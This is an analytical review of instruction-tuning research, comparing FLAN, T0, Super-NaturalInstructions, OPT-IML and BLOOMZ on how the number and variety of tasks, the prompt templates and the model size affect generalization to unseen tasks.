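Wei and colleagues kept three task clusters for testing and trained on up to seven others, which held about 40 datasets. They left out the remaining two, paraphrase and reading comprehension with common sense, because these were too similar to the test clusters. The average score on the test clusters rose as they added training clusters and had not levelled off at seven, although adding sentiment analysis helped very little.

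Perhaps the model had little to learn from sentiment analysis. Given a few worked examples, LaMDA-PT could already classify film reviews almost as well as FLAN. But a cluster's contribution also depends on what is already in the mixture, so sentiment analysis might have helped more if it had been added first. Wei and colleagues say the experiment can't show which training cluster contributes most to each test.

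Another problem is that the biggest clusters came first, so each early step added both a new kind of task and many datasets. Either could explain the rising average. Training on the same number of datasets from two clusters and then from seven would have separated the two effects.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues compared T0, trained on 39 datasets, with T0+ and T0++, trained on 49 and 55. Median accuracy rose on all five NLI datasets with each increase.

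However, the datasets added to reach 55 included sentence completion, which the team had held out of T0's training partly because it might be too similar to NLI. Some of the improvement on NLI may therefore come from training on a related task. This objection applies less to the BIG-bench results, where T0++ usually did best of the three models. BIG-bench's logic-grid puzzles, for example, don't obviously resemble any of the added datasets.

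Training on more datasets did not reliably make the model less sensitive to prompt wording. The interquartile range across prompts shrank on only one of the five NLI datasets after the first increase in datasets and on two after the second. The range can also widen because performance improves, as it did on ANLI, where some prompts always did poorly while the others got better. Adding prompts for each dataset reduced the range more often than adding datasets did.

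### What does each further gain cost?

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of order by drawing their training tasks at random. They used the 3-billion-parameter T5 and the 119 English test tasks, and found that the score grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks, up to all 757. In other words, multiplying the number of tasks by a given factor always adds about the same number of points:

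$$S(n) \approx a + b \log_2 n$$

Here $S(n)$ is the ROUGE-L score after training on $n$ tasks, $a$ is a constant, and $b$ is the gain from doubling the number of tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with the full training set. This is a gain of 5.9 points over about 2.6 doublings, so $b$ is roughly 2.3 points.

At that rate, 100 new tasks would add about 1.9 points for a model trained on 128 tasks, but only 0.4 points for one trained on 757. The second model would need another 757 tasks to gain 2.3 points, and about 1,500 more to gain the next 2.3.

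The 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 12.3 points below the T5 model finetuned on the test tasks. Closing that gap with new tasks alone would take about 40 times as many tasks, or roughly 31,000. This assumes that the larger model improves at the same rate and that the trend continues far beyond the range Wang and colleagues measured, neither of which is certain. A larger base model would also close some of the gap.

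New tasks also take a lot of work to make. Super-NaturalInstructions needed 88 contributors, and each submission typically went through four to six rounds of review over several days. A log-linear trend has no fixed ceiling, but a team that writes tasks by hand will run out of people long before additional tasks stop improving the model.

Even with random sampling, the curve shows the combined effect of the number and variety of tasks, because a larger sample will usually include more types of task.

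### Do more examples of each task help?

Labelled examples are much easier to get than new tasks, since many of the source datasets already contain thousands, but they are also much less useful. Wang and colleagues varied the number of training examples per task and found that the score stopped improving at about 64, or around 2% of the average task's 3,106 examples. Across 757 tasks, that is only about 48,000 examples.

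This is unlike ordinary supervised training, where more examples usually help, probably because Wang and colleagues test the model on tasks it wasn't trained on. After the first few dozen examples, more examples mostly make the model better at the training task, and they warn that the model may overfit to the training tasks.

Iyer and colleagues tested something similar by varying the cap on the weight of large datasets. With a cap of 128, a dataset with 50,000 examples appears in training no more often than one with 128. They trained the 30-billion-parameter OPT for 4,000 steps with each of eight caps, and once without a cap. These are some of the zero-shot scores, mostly in ROUGE-L. The scores for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, are accuracies.

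| Cap | Cause and effect (type held out) | Word analogies (type held out) | MMLU (type seen in training) | Question answering (same tasks as in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 61.4 | 12.1 | 42.5 | 86.9 |
| 4,096 | 63.5 | 17.2 | 41.5 | 87.6 |
| None | 59.2 | 8.8 | 39.2 | 84.6 |

A cap of 4,096 gave the best average, but a cap of 128 came close, and every cap gave a better average than no cap. The word-analogy scores vary erratically from one cap to the next, so the 4,096 cap's lead on word analogies may be due to chance.

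The cap limits how often the model sees a dataset, not how many different examples it can see from it, so this result doesn't directly repeat the 64-example result, but it is consistent with it. Giving large datasets more of the training time doesn't help much, and without a cap they take time away from the smaller ones.

### Is it the number of tasks or the number of kinds?

OPT-IML has the most informative tests of this question because it measured three levels of generalization. Some test tasks belonged to types absent from training, some were new tasks of a familiar type, and the rest were tasks the model had trained on, tested with new examples. To prevent leaks between training and test tasks, Iyer and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both and inspected about 14,000 suspicious pairs by hand.

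They began with random samples of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, each containing the smaller ones. As the number of tasks grew, scores improved on both levels of unseen task but stayed the same on tasks the model had trained on, even when the larger samples included more tasks of the same type.

The team then added whole clusters, from 4 to 93, starting with the largest. The first four already contained 673 of the 1,545 training tasks, so the number of clusters grew 23-fold while the number of tasks grew only 2.3-fold. This makes it a better test of variety than FLAN's.

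Zero-shot scores on both levels of unseen task improved as Iyer and colleagues added clusters, but with five worked examples in the prompt, the results were mixed and tended to fall. They suggest that the model was already strong after the first four clusters, which left less room for improvement. Alternatively, variety may mainly help a model work out what an instruction means, which worked examples already show.

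The mixture of sources mattered too. Without reweighting, Super-NaturalInstructions would have supplied 71% of the training examples because it has so many tasks, and FLAN would have supplied only 5%. Iyer and colleagues tried ten mixtures and chose one with 25% from Super-NaturalInstructions, 20% from FLAN and 45% from PromptSource, the wider collection of prompts that P3 comes from.

Changing the proportions of the training mixture raised the zero-shot score on FLAN's held-out tasks from 79.2 to 88.8. The number of available tasks stayed the same, so a large share of one prompt style seems to have been hurting the model's performance on another. But the new mixture also lowered the score on reasoning tasks from 23.4 to 13.1 when the prompt included five worked examples, so the best mixture depends on what the model is for.

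The worst mixture on average was the one that left out the four smallest sources. Iyer and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity helps. It's fairly weak evidence, because a similar mixture that gave these sources 6% of the training examples did only slightly better on most tests. On FLAN's held-out tasks, for instance, it scored 86.8, compared with 86.0 for the worst mixture.

Adding a small amount of reasoning data had a much clearer effect. The team added 14 datasets whose target answers give the reasoning before the conclusion. On two held-out reasoning tasks, the ROUGE-L score rose from 12.2 to 31.6. Held-out tasks of other kinds, including word analogies and cause and effect, also improved. The overall gains were largest when these datasets made up 1% of the training mixture, and some gains shrank at 2% and 4%.

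The number of training tasks doesn't predict performance well when the models differ in other ways. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, OPT-IML did worse than versions of PaLM and T5 that Google had finetuned on about 1,800 tasks. At 2.3 points per doubling, going from OPT-IML's 1,545 tasks to 1,800 would add only about half a point, so something else, such as the base models, must explain most of the gap.

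### Why did multilingual data improve English results?

BLOOMZ and mT0 were trained on xP3, which adds new kinds of task and new languages to P3. Although English makes up a smaller share of xP3 than of P3, Muennighoff and colleagues found that both models beat their P3-trained counterparts on held-out tasks in English.

mT0 also beat T0 in English, although T0's pretraining and finetuning were both in English. The two models have about the same number of parameters if we ignore the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers and take up more space in a multilingual model. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the additional tasks and prompts in xP3 are worth more than a larger share of English text.

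This may be right, but xP3 changed the tasks, the prompts and the languages at once. The improvement in English could come from the new kinds of task, such as translation and writing code, from the new prompts, or from training on familiar tasks like question answering in other languages. To tell these apart, the team would need at least two more training runs: one on P3 translated into other languages, with no new tasks, and one on P3 with the new kinds of task in English only.

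Comparing mT0 with T0 is even less clean, because they started from different base models. A similar comparison from Super-NaturalInstructions gives the opposite result. The multilingual mTk-Instruct had 1,271 training tasks available, compared with 757 for Tk-Instruct, but scored five points lower in English. If only the number of tasks mattered, the log-linear trend would predict that mTk-Instruct would score almost two points higher.

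Here too, one model started from mT5 and the other from T5, so the result doesn't prove that the extra languages did harm. Together, the two comparisons show that adding tasks in other languages doesn't reliably improve performance in English. The best evidence that xP3 does improve it is the comparison between BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-P3, which share a base model.

### A controlled test of variety

Real tasks differ in so many ways that it's hard to change one thing at a time, so Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used an artificial problem. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model has to apply it to the first match in a longer string. For example, the rule "replace *ab* with *q*" turns *cabbab* into *cqbab*. The test uses rules that were not in the training data.

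The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples. They held this total fixed and changed only the number of different rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

| Different rules | Examples of each rule | Result on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | More than 3,300 | Never generalizes |
| About 400 | About 2,500 | Sharp rise in accuracy |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | Always generalizes |

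Models trained on at least 1,000 rules still generalized when the researchers divided the million examples among so many rules that each appeared only a handful of times. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a task needs few examples, and it is stronger evidence because the total amount of data stayed fixed.

Training on many rules was not enough on its own, though. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues restricted the training rules to strings with repeated letters (*aaabbbccc*), repeated sequences (*abcabc*) or mirrored sequences (*abccbaabc*). A model trained on only one of these patterns could handle new rules with the same amount of repetition, but scored zero on less restricted strings. Combining repeated letters with repeated sequences didn't help. A model trained on all three patterns could handle the less restricted strings if it had seen more than 500 rules.

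This separates the effect of number from that of variety, which none of the experiments with real tasks could do. Training on many similar instructions taught the model to follow new instructions only if they were of the same sort.

Varied inputs also helped. The researchers changed how often the string to be replaced appeared in each training input, then tested the models on inputs where it appeared between 1 and 20 times. The next table shows the share of correct answers.

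| Appearances in each training input | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Always 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A model trained on 500 rules with varied inputs did better than one trained on 1,000 rules with a single appearance each time. So variety in the inputs can partly make up for having fewer rules, but with only 200 rules, no amount of it helped.

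Imbalance also does less harm in large collections. When a few rules supplied most of the training examples, models trained on 1,000 rules got much worse, while models trained on 10,000 or 100,000 got only slightly worse. An uneven mixture has fewer rules that the model sees often enough to learn from, which matters most when the collection barely had enough rules to begin with. Real collections have the same imbalance, and one way to reduce it is to cap the number of examples taken from each large dataset, as OPT-IML did.

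Zhang and colleagues checked their main result on a pretrained model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Simply replacing a word in a sentence would have been too easy for it, so it also had to encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. In 40% of the examples, the word to be replaced wasn't in the sentence, and the right answer was to copy the sentence unchanged. Llama 2 got only these copying cases right when trained on few different instructions, but learned to do the replacement and encryption too when trained on more.

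The threshold of 400 rules shouldn't be taken as a target for real instruction tuning, because the rules are all versions of a single operation. Wei and colleagues would have put them in one cluster. A new replacement rule is much closer to the training data than NLI is to translation or summarisation. T0 improved on NLI with just 39 datasets, probably because its base model had already learned a lot about language, whereas the small GPT-2 models were trained from scratch.

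The sharp threshold also contrasts with the smooth curve that Wang and colleagues found. But their curve is an average over 119 test tasks, so it could rise smoothly even if the model suddenly became able to do each task at a different point. Separate curves for each test task would show whether that happens.

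## How much did the wording and number of prompt templates matter?

Phrasing the training tasks as instructions accounts for roughly half of FLAN's improvement over its base model. Writing more templates for each dataset helped T0 somewhat and FLAN hardly at all. Performance dropped much more when the test prompts had a different layout from the training prompts.

### Does the training need instructions at all?

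Wei and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks is enough to improve a model on new ones, whatever the prompts look like. They finetuned LaMDA-PT on the same data in two stripped-down formats. One had no template, so the model received "The dog runs." and had to produce "Le chien court." The other added only a label naming the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

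The table shows average scores on four held-out clusters. The top row averages LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on the same datasets.

| Format in training | Format in testing | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| No template | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
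| Label | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Label | Label | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Finetuning without templates did not improve performance on average. An English sentence alone could be an input for translation or sentiment classification, so the model had to infer the task from the form of the input. It also wasn't trained to connect requests with answers.

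Labels brought the average about halfway from LaMDA-PT's score to FLAN's, so about half of FLAN's gain seems to come from practising tasks that the model can tell apart, and the other half from training on instructions. The split is approximate because LaMDA-PT was given prompts written for GPT-3, not FLAN's instructions.

The model finetuned only on labels translated better when given an instruction (25.9) than when given a label (21.9). It must have learned some of what instructions mean during pretraining.

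NLI is the exception, with the model that used labels throughout scoring 60.2, four points more than FLAN. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the tiny CommitmentBank test, where the label model scored 83.9 and FLAN averaged 64.1. But even without it, FLAN was not ahead, averaging 54.2 on the other four NLI datasets to the label model's 54.3. The evidence that instructions help therefore comes from the other three clusters, even though NLI is the test that FLAN, T0 and BLOOMZ have in common.

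Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the 3-billion-parameter T5. When given definitions of held-out tasks, the model scored 33.3 if it had been trained on short labels and 45.0 if it had been trained on definitions. This agreement with FLAN's result is more convincing because the tasks, base model and scoring all differ.

### How many prompts does each dataset need?

Webson and colleagues trained versions of T0 on the same 39 datasets, for the same number of steps, with different numbers of prompts per dataset. One version had a single randomly chosen prompt for each dataset. Another had every prompt that asks for the dataset's original task, an average of 5.7 per dataset. The full T0 averaged 8.03 because it also had prompts that change the task. The untuned T5 was the version with no prompts.

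Each test dataset has several prompts of its own, so each model gets several accuracies for it. The median is the middle one, and it shows what to expect from an ordinary prompt. The interquartile range measures how much the wording matters:

$$\text{IQR} = Q_3 - Q_1$$

A quarter of the prompts have accuracy below $Q_1$, and a quarter have accuracy above $Q_3$. If the range between them is 10 points, the middle half of the prompts have accuracies within 10 points of each other.

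| Average prompts per dataset | Median accuracy | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | Could improve substantially | No consistent change |
| From 1 to 5.7 | Rose on 8 of 11 datasets | Fell on 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 | Rose on 9 of 11 datasets | Fell on 8 of 11 |

Even one prompt per dataset improved performance on held-out tasks, but it didn't reliably make the model less sensitive to wording. Webson and colleagues conclude that more prompts lead to better and more robust generalization.

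These counts are modest evidence. If extra prompts had no effect and each dataset were equally likely to go up or down, the median would rise on at least 8 of 11 datasets about 11% of the time, and the range would fall on at least 7 about 27% of the time. The datasets also aren't independent, since three of them are rounds of ANLI. The single-prompt model depended on one random draw, so different prompts might have given a better or worse starting point. Still, both increases in the number of prompts improved both measures, which is less likely to happen by chance than any one of the counts.

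### Do prompts that invert the task help?

The prompts that raised T0's average number of prompts per dataset from 5.7 to 8.03 ask for something other than the original task. Inverted prompts, for example, give the model an answer and ask for a plausible question, or give it a summary and ask for the document. FLAN and xP3 also include inverted prompts, but only the T0 paper measured their effect.

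Inverted prompts are almost new tasks, since writing a question takes different skills from answering one. Adding them increases the variety of both tasks and wording, and either could explain the gain on 9 of 11 datasets. Replacing them with an equal number of ordinary prompts would show which one does.

They didn't help everywhere. Webson and colleagues also tested the models on WinoBias, which asks whom a pronoun in a sentence refers to. WinoBias was designed to measure gender bias, so the right answer fits an occupational stereotype in some sentences and contradicts one in others. Coreference resolution was a held-out task, so the scores also measure generalization to a new task. The table gives the average accuracy over six prompts.

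| Average prompts per dataset | Type 1, fits stereotype | Type 1, contradicts it | Type 2, fits stereotype | Type 2, contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7 | 60.5 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| 5.7 (original tasks only) | 78.1 | 67.7 | 85.2 | 82.3 |
| 8.03 (with inverted tasks) | 68.0 | 61.9 | 79.3 | 76.4 |

More prompts for the original tasks improved all four scores, by between 4 and 13 points. Adding the inverted prompts then lowered all four, by between 6 and 10 points, which left the model about as accurate overall as it had been with one prompt per dataset. (The gap between the two kinds of type 1 sentence did shrink, from 10.4 points to 6.0.)

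The scoring may be part of the reason. In this test the model wrote its own answer, which counted as correct if it contained the right noun. Training the model to write questions and documents might have made it more likely to write something else. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that inverted prompts always help.

### Why did extra templates do so little for FLAN?

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset because they expected a model trained on only one template to overfit to its wording. They tested this by training on 1, 4 or 10 templates per dataset, using either one dataset or up to four from each of seven clusters.

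*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* found that adding datasets to each cluster raised the average score on held-out clusters by almost 10%. Adding templates had a very small effect when each cluster had one dataset, and none when it had four. The paper suggests that a model as large as FLAN may not easily overfit to a single task, so it needs varied wording less.

FLAN and T0 disagree about whether more prompts raise typical accuracy, but their results don't conflict on robustness to prompt wording. The FLAN experiment measured average performance, not the spread between test prompts, so extra templates could have made FLAN more robust without this showing up in the results.

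Webson and colleagues think their prompts helped more because they varied more in length and creativity. One of their prompts for paraphrase data, for example, is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions are duplicates that should be merged. Ten short variations on "do these questions mean the same?" would give a model much less to learn from.

The difference in length has some independent support. Wang and colleagues found that the instructions in PromptSource, which P3 comes from, average 24.8 words, about three times as many as FLAN's. The P3 team also encouraged contributors to write in an open style, as long as a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task could understand the prompt.

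But FLAN and T0 differ in more than the length and variety of their prompts. FLAN is also much larger and has a different architecture, and either could affect how easily a model overfits to one wording. The number of datasets probably isn't the explanation. T0 was trained on 39 datasets, compared with at most 28 in FLAN's larger setting, so if T0 had followed FLAN's pattern, extra prompts would have made no difference to it. Settling the question would require finetuning one base model separately on FLAN's templates and on P3's, with the same datasets and the same number of prompts per dataset.

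### Can a model trained on definitions learn from examples?

Templates can also differ in what they contain. Wang and colleagues tested each of their 3-billion-parameter models on the other models' formats as well as its own. These are some of the ROUGE-L scores:

| Trained on | Tested on the definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label only | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
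| The definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

All four models share the same base model and training tasks, so the differences within a column come from the training format. When prompted with two examples, the model trained on definitions scores 13 points lower than the model trained on examples. When prompted with definitions, the model trained on examples does even worse, scoring less than half as high as the model trained on definitions.

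It also scores 11 points lower than the model trained on labels, which wasn't trained on definitions either. Training on examples therefore seems to have done some harm. Perhaps the model had learned to work out the task from the examples, and was poor at identifying it without them.

The model trained on both formats scores within three points of the best result in every column. When the prompt already contains a definition, adding two examples raises this model's score by 12 points, compared with only 1.4 for the model trained on definitions alone. At least at this size, a model that has never seen worked examples during instruction tuning gains little from them later.

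Adding more to the prompt didn't help. Including two negative examples in both training and testing left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations of the examples lowered it to 52.6. Training and testing with four positive examples instead of two gave 53.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models might make better use of negative examples and explanations.

They describe the models trained on both definitions and examples as surprisingly robust. This is true of the formats they tried, but those all used different combinations of the same definitions and examples. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would handle a definition written by someone else in a different style.

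### What does a change of house style cost?

T0 barely beat its untuned base model on Super-NaturalInstructions, and Wang and colleagues suspect the unfamiliar prompt style was the reason. The format experiment gives a rough idea of how much prompt style could explain the small gain.

T0 had never trained with worked examples, so its closest match in the table is the model trained on definitions alone and tested with definitions and examples. That model scored 46.4, eight points below the model trained on both. T0 scored almost 30 points below Tk-Instruct, so its lack of training with examples is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

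The rest could come from other aspects of style, such as the length of the definitions or the use of arbitrary codes as answers. It could also come from the training tasks, which were different and far fewer for T0. Only training T0 on its own datasets in Super-NaturalInstructions format would separate the effect of style from that of the training tasks.

The opposite result, where mT0 beat mTk-Instruct on the conversational prompts of Sutawika and colleagues, has the same weakness, because those two models also trained on different tasks. The test also favored mT0 because its prompts came from PromptSource, like those in the P3 part of mT0's training data. Each team's model therefore did better on prompts in the style it had trained on, and neither result shows which training collection is better in general.

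### How sensitive to wording were the tuned models?

Instruction tuning is supposed to save users from searching for the right wording. Users seem to have needed that search with GPT-3 on RTE, where it did little better than chance with nine of the ten prompts Webson and colleagues gave it.

The tenth prompt was identical to the one GPT-3's developers had published, but it scored 58.8%, less than the 63.5% they had reported. Based on these results, the team believed that the developers had tried several prompts and published the best one. The team also suggested that T0 could be more robust to wording than GPT-3.

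The comparison also shows why the interquartile range is misleading on its own, since a small range indicates robustness only if the median is well above chance. GPT-3's range over the nine poor prompts was only 1.28 points, but its median was 52.96%, which means that the prompts all failed about equally.

FLAN was still sensitive to wording on some tasks. Wei and colleagues report the standard deviation across templates, which is roughly how far a typical template's score is from the average.

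| Dataset | Task | FLAN, zero-shot | FLAN, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank | NLI | 64.1 ± 14.7 | 82.6 ± 4.4 |
| RTE | NLI | 78.3 ± 7.9 | 79.9 ± 6.9 |
| SNLI | NLI | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 62.3 ± 2.4 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 61.5 ± 6.5 | 66.2 ± 0.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 80.2 ± 3.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| StoryCloze | Choosing an ending | 92.2 ± 1.3 | 93.3 ± 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a continuation | 56.4 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.2 |

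Wording mattered most on tasks where the model had to compare two sentences and give a label such as "yes" or "no", and least on tasks where it chose between possible continuations of a text. Translated prompts followed the same pattern, hurting BLOOMZ badly on natural language inference (NLI) and hardly at all on sentence completion.

Worked examples reduced the variation between templates on average in every task cluster, though the variation hardly changed on some individual datasets, such as RTE. Users who supply a few examples therefore have less reason to worry about wording, but they lose the convenience of zero-shot prompting.

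Sutawika and colleagues found that the accuracy of their multilingual instruction-tuned models still varied substantially from prompt to prompt, and they note that users may need to experiment with wording. All these measurements date from 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of how sensitive current models are.

A high median can hide prompts on which a model does very badly. On CrowS-Pairs, where the model must identify which of two sentences does or doesn't express a stereotype, T0 had a median accuracy of 83.8% but a mean of only 59.2%. T0 must have scored 83.8% or more on at least half of the prompts, so it can't have averaged more than about 35% on the rest, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some prompts may have asked for the stereotyped sentence and others for its opposite. If so, a model that always picked the same sentence would produce this split.

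## How large did the model have to be?

Instruction tuning can work in models with fewer than a billion parameters, although larger models usually gain more from it. In 2021, Wei and colleagues found that tuning improved their two largest models on held-out tasks but made the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse. However, T0, Tk-Instruct and BLOOMZ all showed gains with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

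| Model | Design | Sizes tested | Result at the small end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Decoder-only | 422 million, 2, 8, 68 and 137 billion | Worse at 8 billion and below |
| T0 | Encoder-decoder | 3 and 11 billion | Clearly better on 5 of 11 datasets at 3 billion |
| Tk-Instruct | Encoder-decoder | Several sizes of T5, up to 11 billion | Steady improvement with size, and a useful model at about 770 million |
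| BLOOMZ | Decoder-only | 560 million to 176 billion | Better at 560 million |

### Do small models run out of room?

One possible explanation, from Wei and colleagues, is that learning the roughly 40 training datasets may use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving it worse at new tasks. A large model would have capacity left over and would also learn how to follow instructions.

T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 on the held-out English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions after training on the benchmark's 757 training tasks. The untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2. This counts against the idea that 40 datasets use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. If they did, 757 tasks should have been far too many for T5-large, even allowing for how narrowly Super-NaturalInstructions defines a task.

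The evidence better fits a weaker version of the explanation, in which limited capacity may shrink the benefit of tuning without making tuning harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the average gap between BLOOM and BLOOMZ grew significantly with size, and that larger models did better in every language evaluated. Even the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM scores close to chance on these tests, so the gap widens mainly because BLOOMZ improves.

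In code writing, the pattern was reversed. In the HumanEval benchmark, a model completes a Python function from its description. Tuning raised the share of problems that the 560-million-parameter BLOOM solved at the first attempt from 0.82% to 2.18%, made little difference at 3 billion parameters, and lowered the share from 15.52% to 12.06% at 176 billion. Because xP3 includes programming tasks, this doesn't test generalization to a new task, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning harms small models in particular.

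The capacity explanation would be easy to test directly by tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5, 10, 20 and 40 datasets and checking whether the damage grows with the number of datasets.

### Did the small models have anything to lose?

Sanh, Webson and colleagues were surprised by FLAN's result because they had seen improvements at 3 billion parameters. The table shows median accuracy across prompts. The untuned scores appear to come from the 11-billion-parameter T5, so they are only a rough baseline for the smaller T0.

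| Dataset | Chance | Untuned T5 | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 50 | 48.85 | 85.09 | 94.71 |
| COPA | 50 | 55.00 | 74.92 | 90.79 |
| CommitmentBank | 33.3 | 33.93 | 50.00 | 78.57 |
| RTE | 50 | 51.81 | 64.08 | 81.23 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 50 | 57.69 | 64.42 | 64.42 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 33.3 | 32.85 | 33.65 | 44.70 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 50.71 | 50.51 | 60.46 |
| WiC (word senses) | 50 | 50.24 | 50.39 | 57.21 |
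| HellaSwag | 25 | 27.73 | 27.51 | 33.65 |

The smaller T0, with 3 billion parameters, improved on the first five datasets, which make up about half the tests. It stayed at or near chance on the other four datasets and the remaining two rounds of ANLI, while the larger T0 improved on all of them.

The larger model didn't always score higher. On WinoBias, a pronoun test built around occupational stereotypes, the smaller T0 averaged 82.3% on type 1 sentences that fit the stereotype and 70.1% on those that contradict it, while the larger one averaged 68.0% and 61.9%. The smaller model also scored higher on type 2 sentences, though by only 0.1 points on those that contradict the stereotype.

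This experiment could hardly have found that tuning did harm, because the untuned T5 had never learned to follow the instructions it received and already scored close to chance on almost everything. The same is true of BLOOM, which also received instruction-style prompts that nobody had adjusted for it.

FLAN's baseline was probably harder to beat. In the main comparison, Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT GPT-3's prompts, which suit a base model. If they did the same in the size experiment, their untuned 8-billion-parameter model could have scored well above chance, as the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM did on the English StoryCloze with its best prompt.

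FLAN and T0 were also tested on different tasks. One of FLAN's three held-out clusters in this experiment was closed-book question answering, where the model has to recall facts from pretraining. T0 was trained on closed-book question answering and never tested on it as a held-out task. If finetuning makes a small model forget facts, FLAN's tests would be more likely to show it.

The studies made slightly different comparisons. T0 and BLOOMZ show that a small tuned model follows instructions better than an untuned one. FLAN's experiment probably tested whether a small tuned model also beats an untuned model given the kind of prompt the untuned model was built for, which is harder.

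### Was it the design of the model?

Sanh and colleagues suggested two explanations. Their prompts were more varied than FLAN's, and T5 is an encoder-decoder that learned by filling gaps in text, which had often prepared models better for finetuning. BLOOMZ is decoder-only and gained at 560 million parameters, so T5's design can't be the whole explanation.

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind Super-NaturalInstructions, ran a controlled comparison of model designs in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They pretrained six models on the same 168 billion tokens of English web text, then finetuned each on T0's training mixture for 13 billion more tokens.

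In an ordinary decoder, each word's representation depends only on that word and the ones before it, so the representation of an NLI premise can't depend on a hypothesis that comes after it. In an encoder-decoder, the representation of each word in the prompt depends on the words both before and after it. A "non-causal" decoder processes the prompt in the same way, but is a single network like an ordinary decoder.

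The researchers used two sets of tests: T0's 11 held-out datasets with T0's prompts, and a broader collection of about 30 datasets with GPT-3-style prompts. The table shows average accuracy before and after instruction tuning, separated by an arrow.

| Design | Parameters | Pretraining | T0's tests (chance 41.7) | Broader tests (chance about 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | 4.8 billion | Continuing text | 42.4 → 51.4 | 44.2 → 50.4 |
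| Ordinary decoder | 4.8 billion | Filling gaps | – → 50.3 | – → 47.1 |
| Non-causal decoder | 4.8 billion | Continuing text | 41.8 → 54.0 | 43.5 → 48.9 |
| Non-causal decoder | 4.8 billion | Filling gaps | – → 55.2 | – → 51.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | Continuing text | 41.7 → 45.8 | 39.9 → 44.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | 11 billion | Filling gaps | – → 60.6 | – → 51.3 |

The model in the first row is the closest to FLAN's small models, because it is decoder-only, was pretrained to continue text, and has fewer than 8 billion parameters. Tuning raised its score by nine points on T0's tests and by six on the broader tests. The untuned model scored 11 points above chance on the broader tests, so tuning could have lowered its score.

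The broader tests include three of T0's training datasets and several familiar kinds of task, such as sentiment classification, so they don't measure only performance on held-out tasks. Even so, this result is strong evidence against a general threshold at 8 billion parameters. It also counts against the capacity explanation, because the model trained on about as many datasets as FLAN's did, and for roughly 50 times as many tokens. If learning the training tasks used up a model's capacity at this size, it should have done so here.

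Architecture and pretraining still affected how much a model gained. The encoder-decoder pretrained to fill gaps in text did best on T0's tests, partly supporting Sanh and colleagues' suggestion. But the encoder-decoder of the same size pretrained to continue text did worst, so neither architecture nor size was enough without the right pretraining.

Another experiment isolates the effect of pretraining better, because every model in it had 4.8 billion parameters and was trained on 219 billion tokens before tuning. An ordinary decoder that had only learned to continue text scored 52.1 on T0's tests. It scored 52.0 when it could read prompts in both directions during tuning. When the researchers also used the last 51 billion tokens of pretraining to teach it to fill gaps in text, the score rose to 54.9. That gain of about three points is useful, but it wouldn't explain why tuning helped one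 small model and harmed another.

That leaves the baseline, the test tasks, the training prompts and the details of finetuning as possible reasons for FLAN's result. Finetuning details can matter a good deal. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, significantly improved performance on new tasks in every design. To isolate the effect of the prompts, a team would need to tune the same 8-billion-parameter model on FLAN's templates and on P3's, then compare both versions with an untuned model using its own best prompts.

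### How did a 13-billion-parameter model beat one of 176 billion?

mT0 has less than a tenth as many parameters as BLOOMZ and trained on the same instructions, but it did better overall on the multilingual held-out tasks. With English prompts, it led by about nine points on XCOPA and ten on XWinograd, and the two were level on XStoryCloze. BLOOMZ was ahead by nearly five points on XNLI, so its size did not go entirely to waste.

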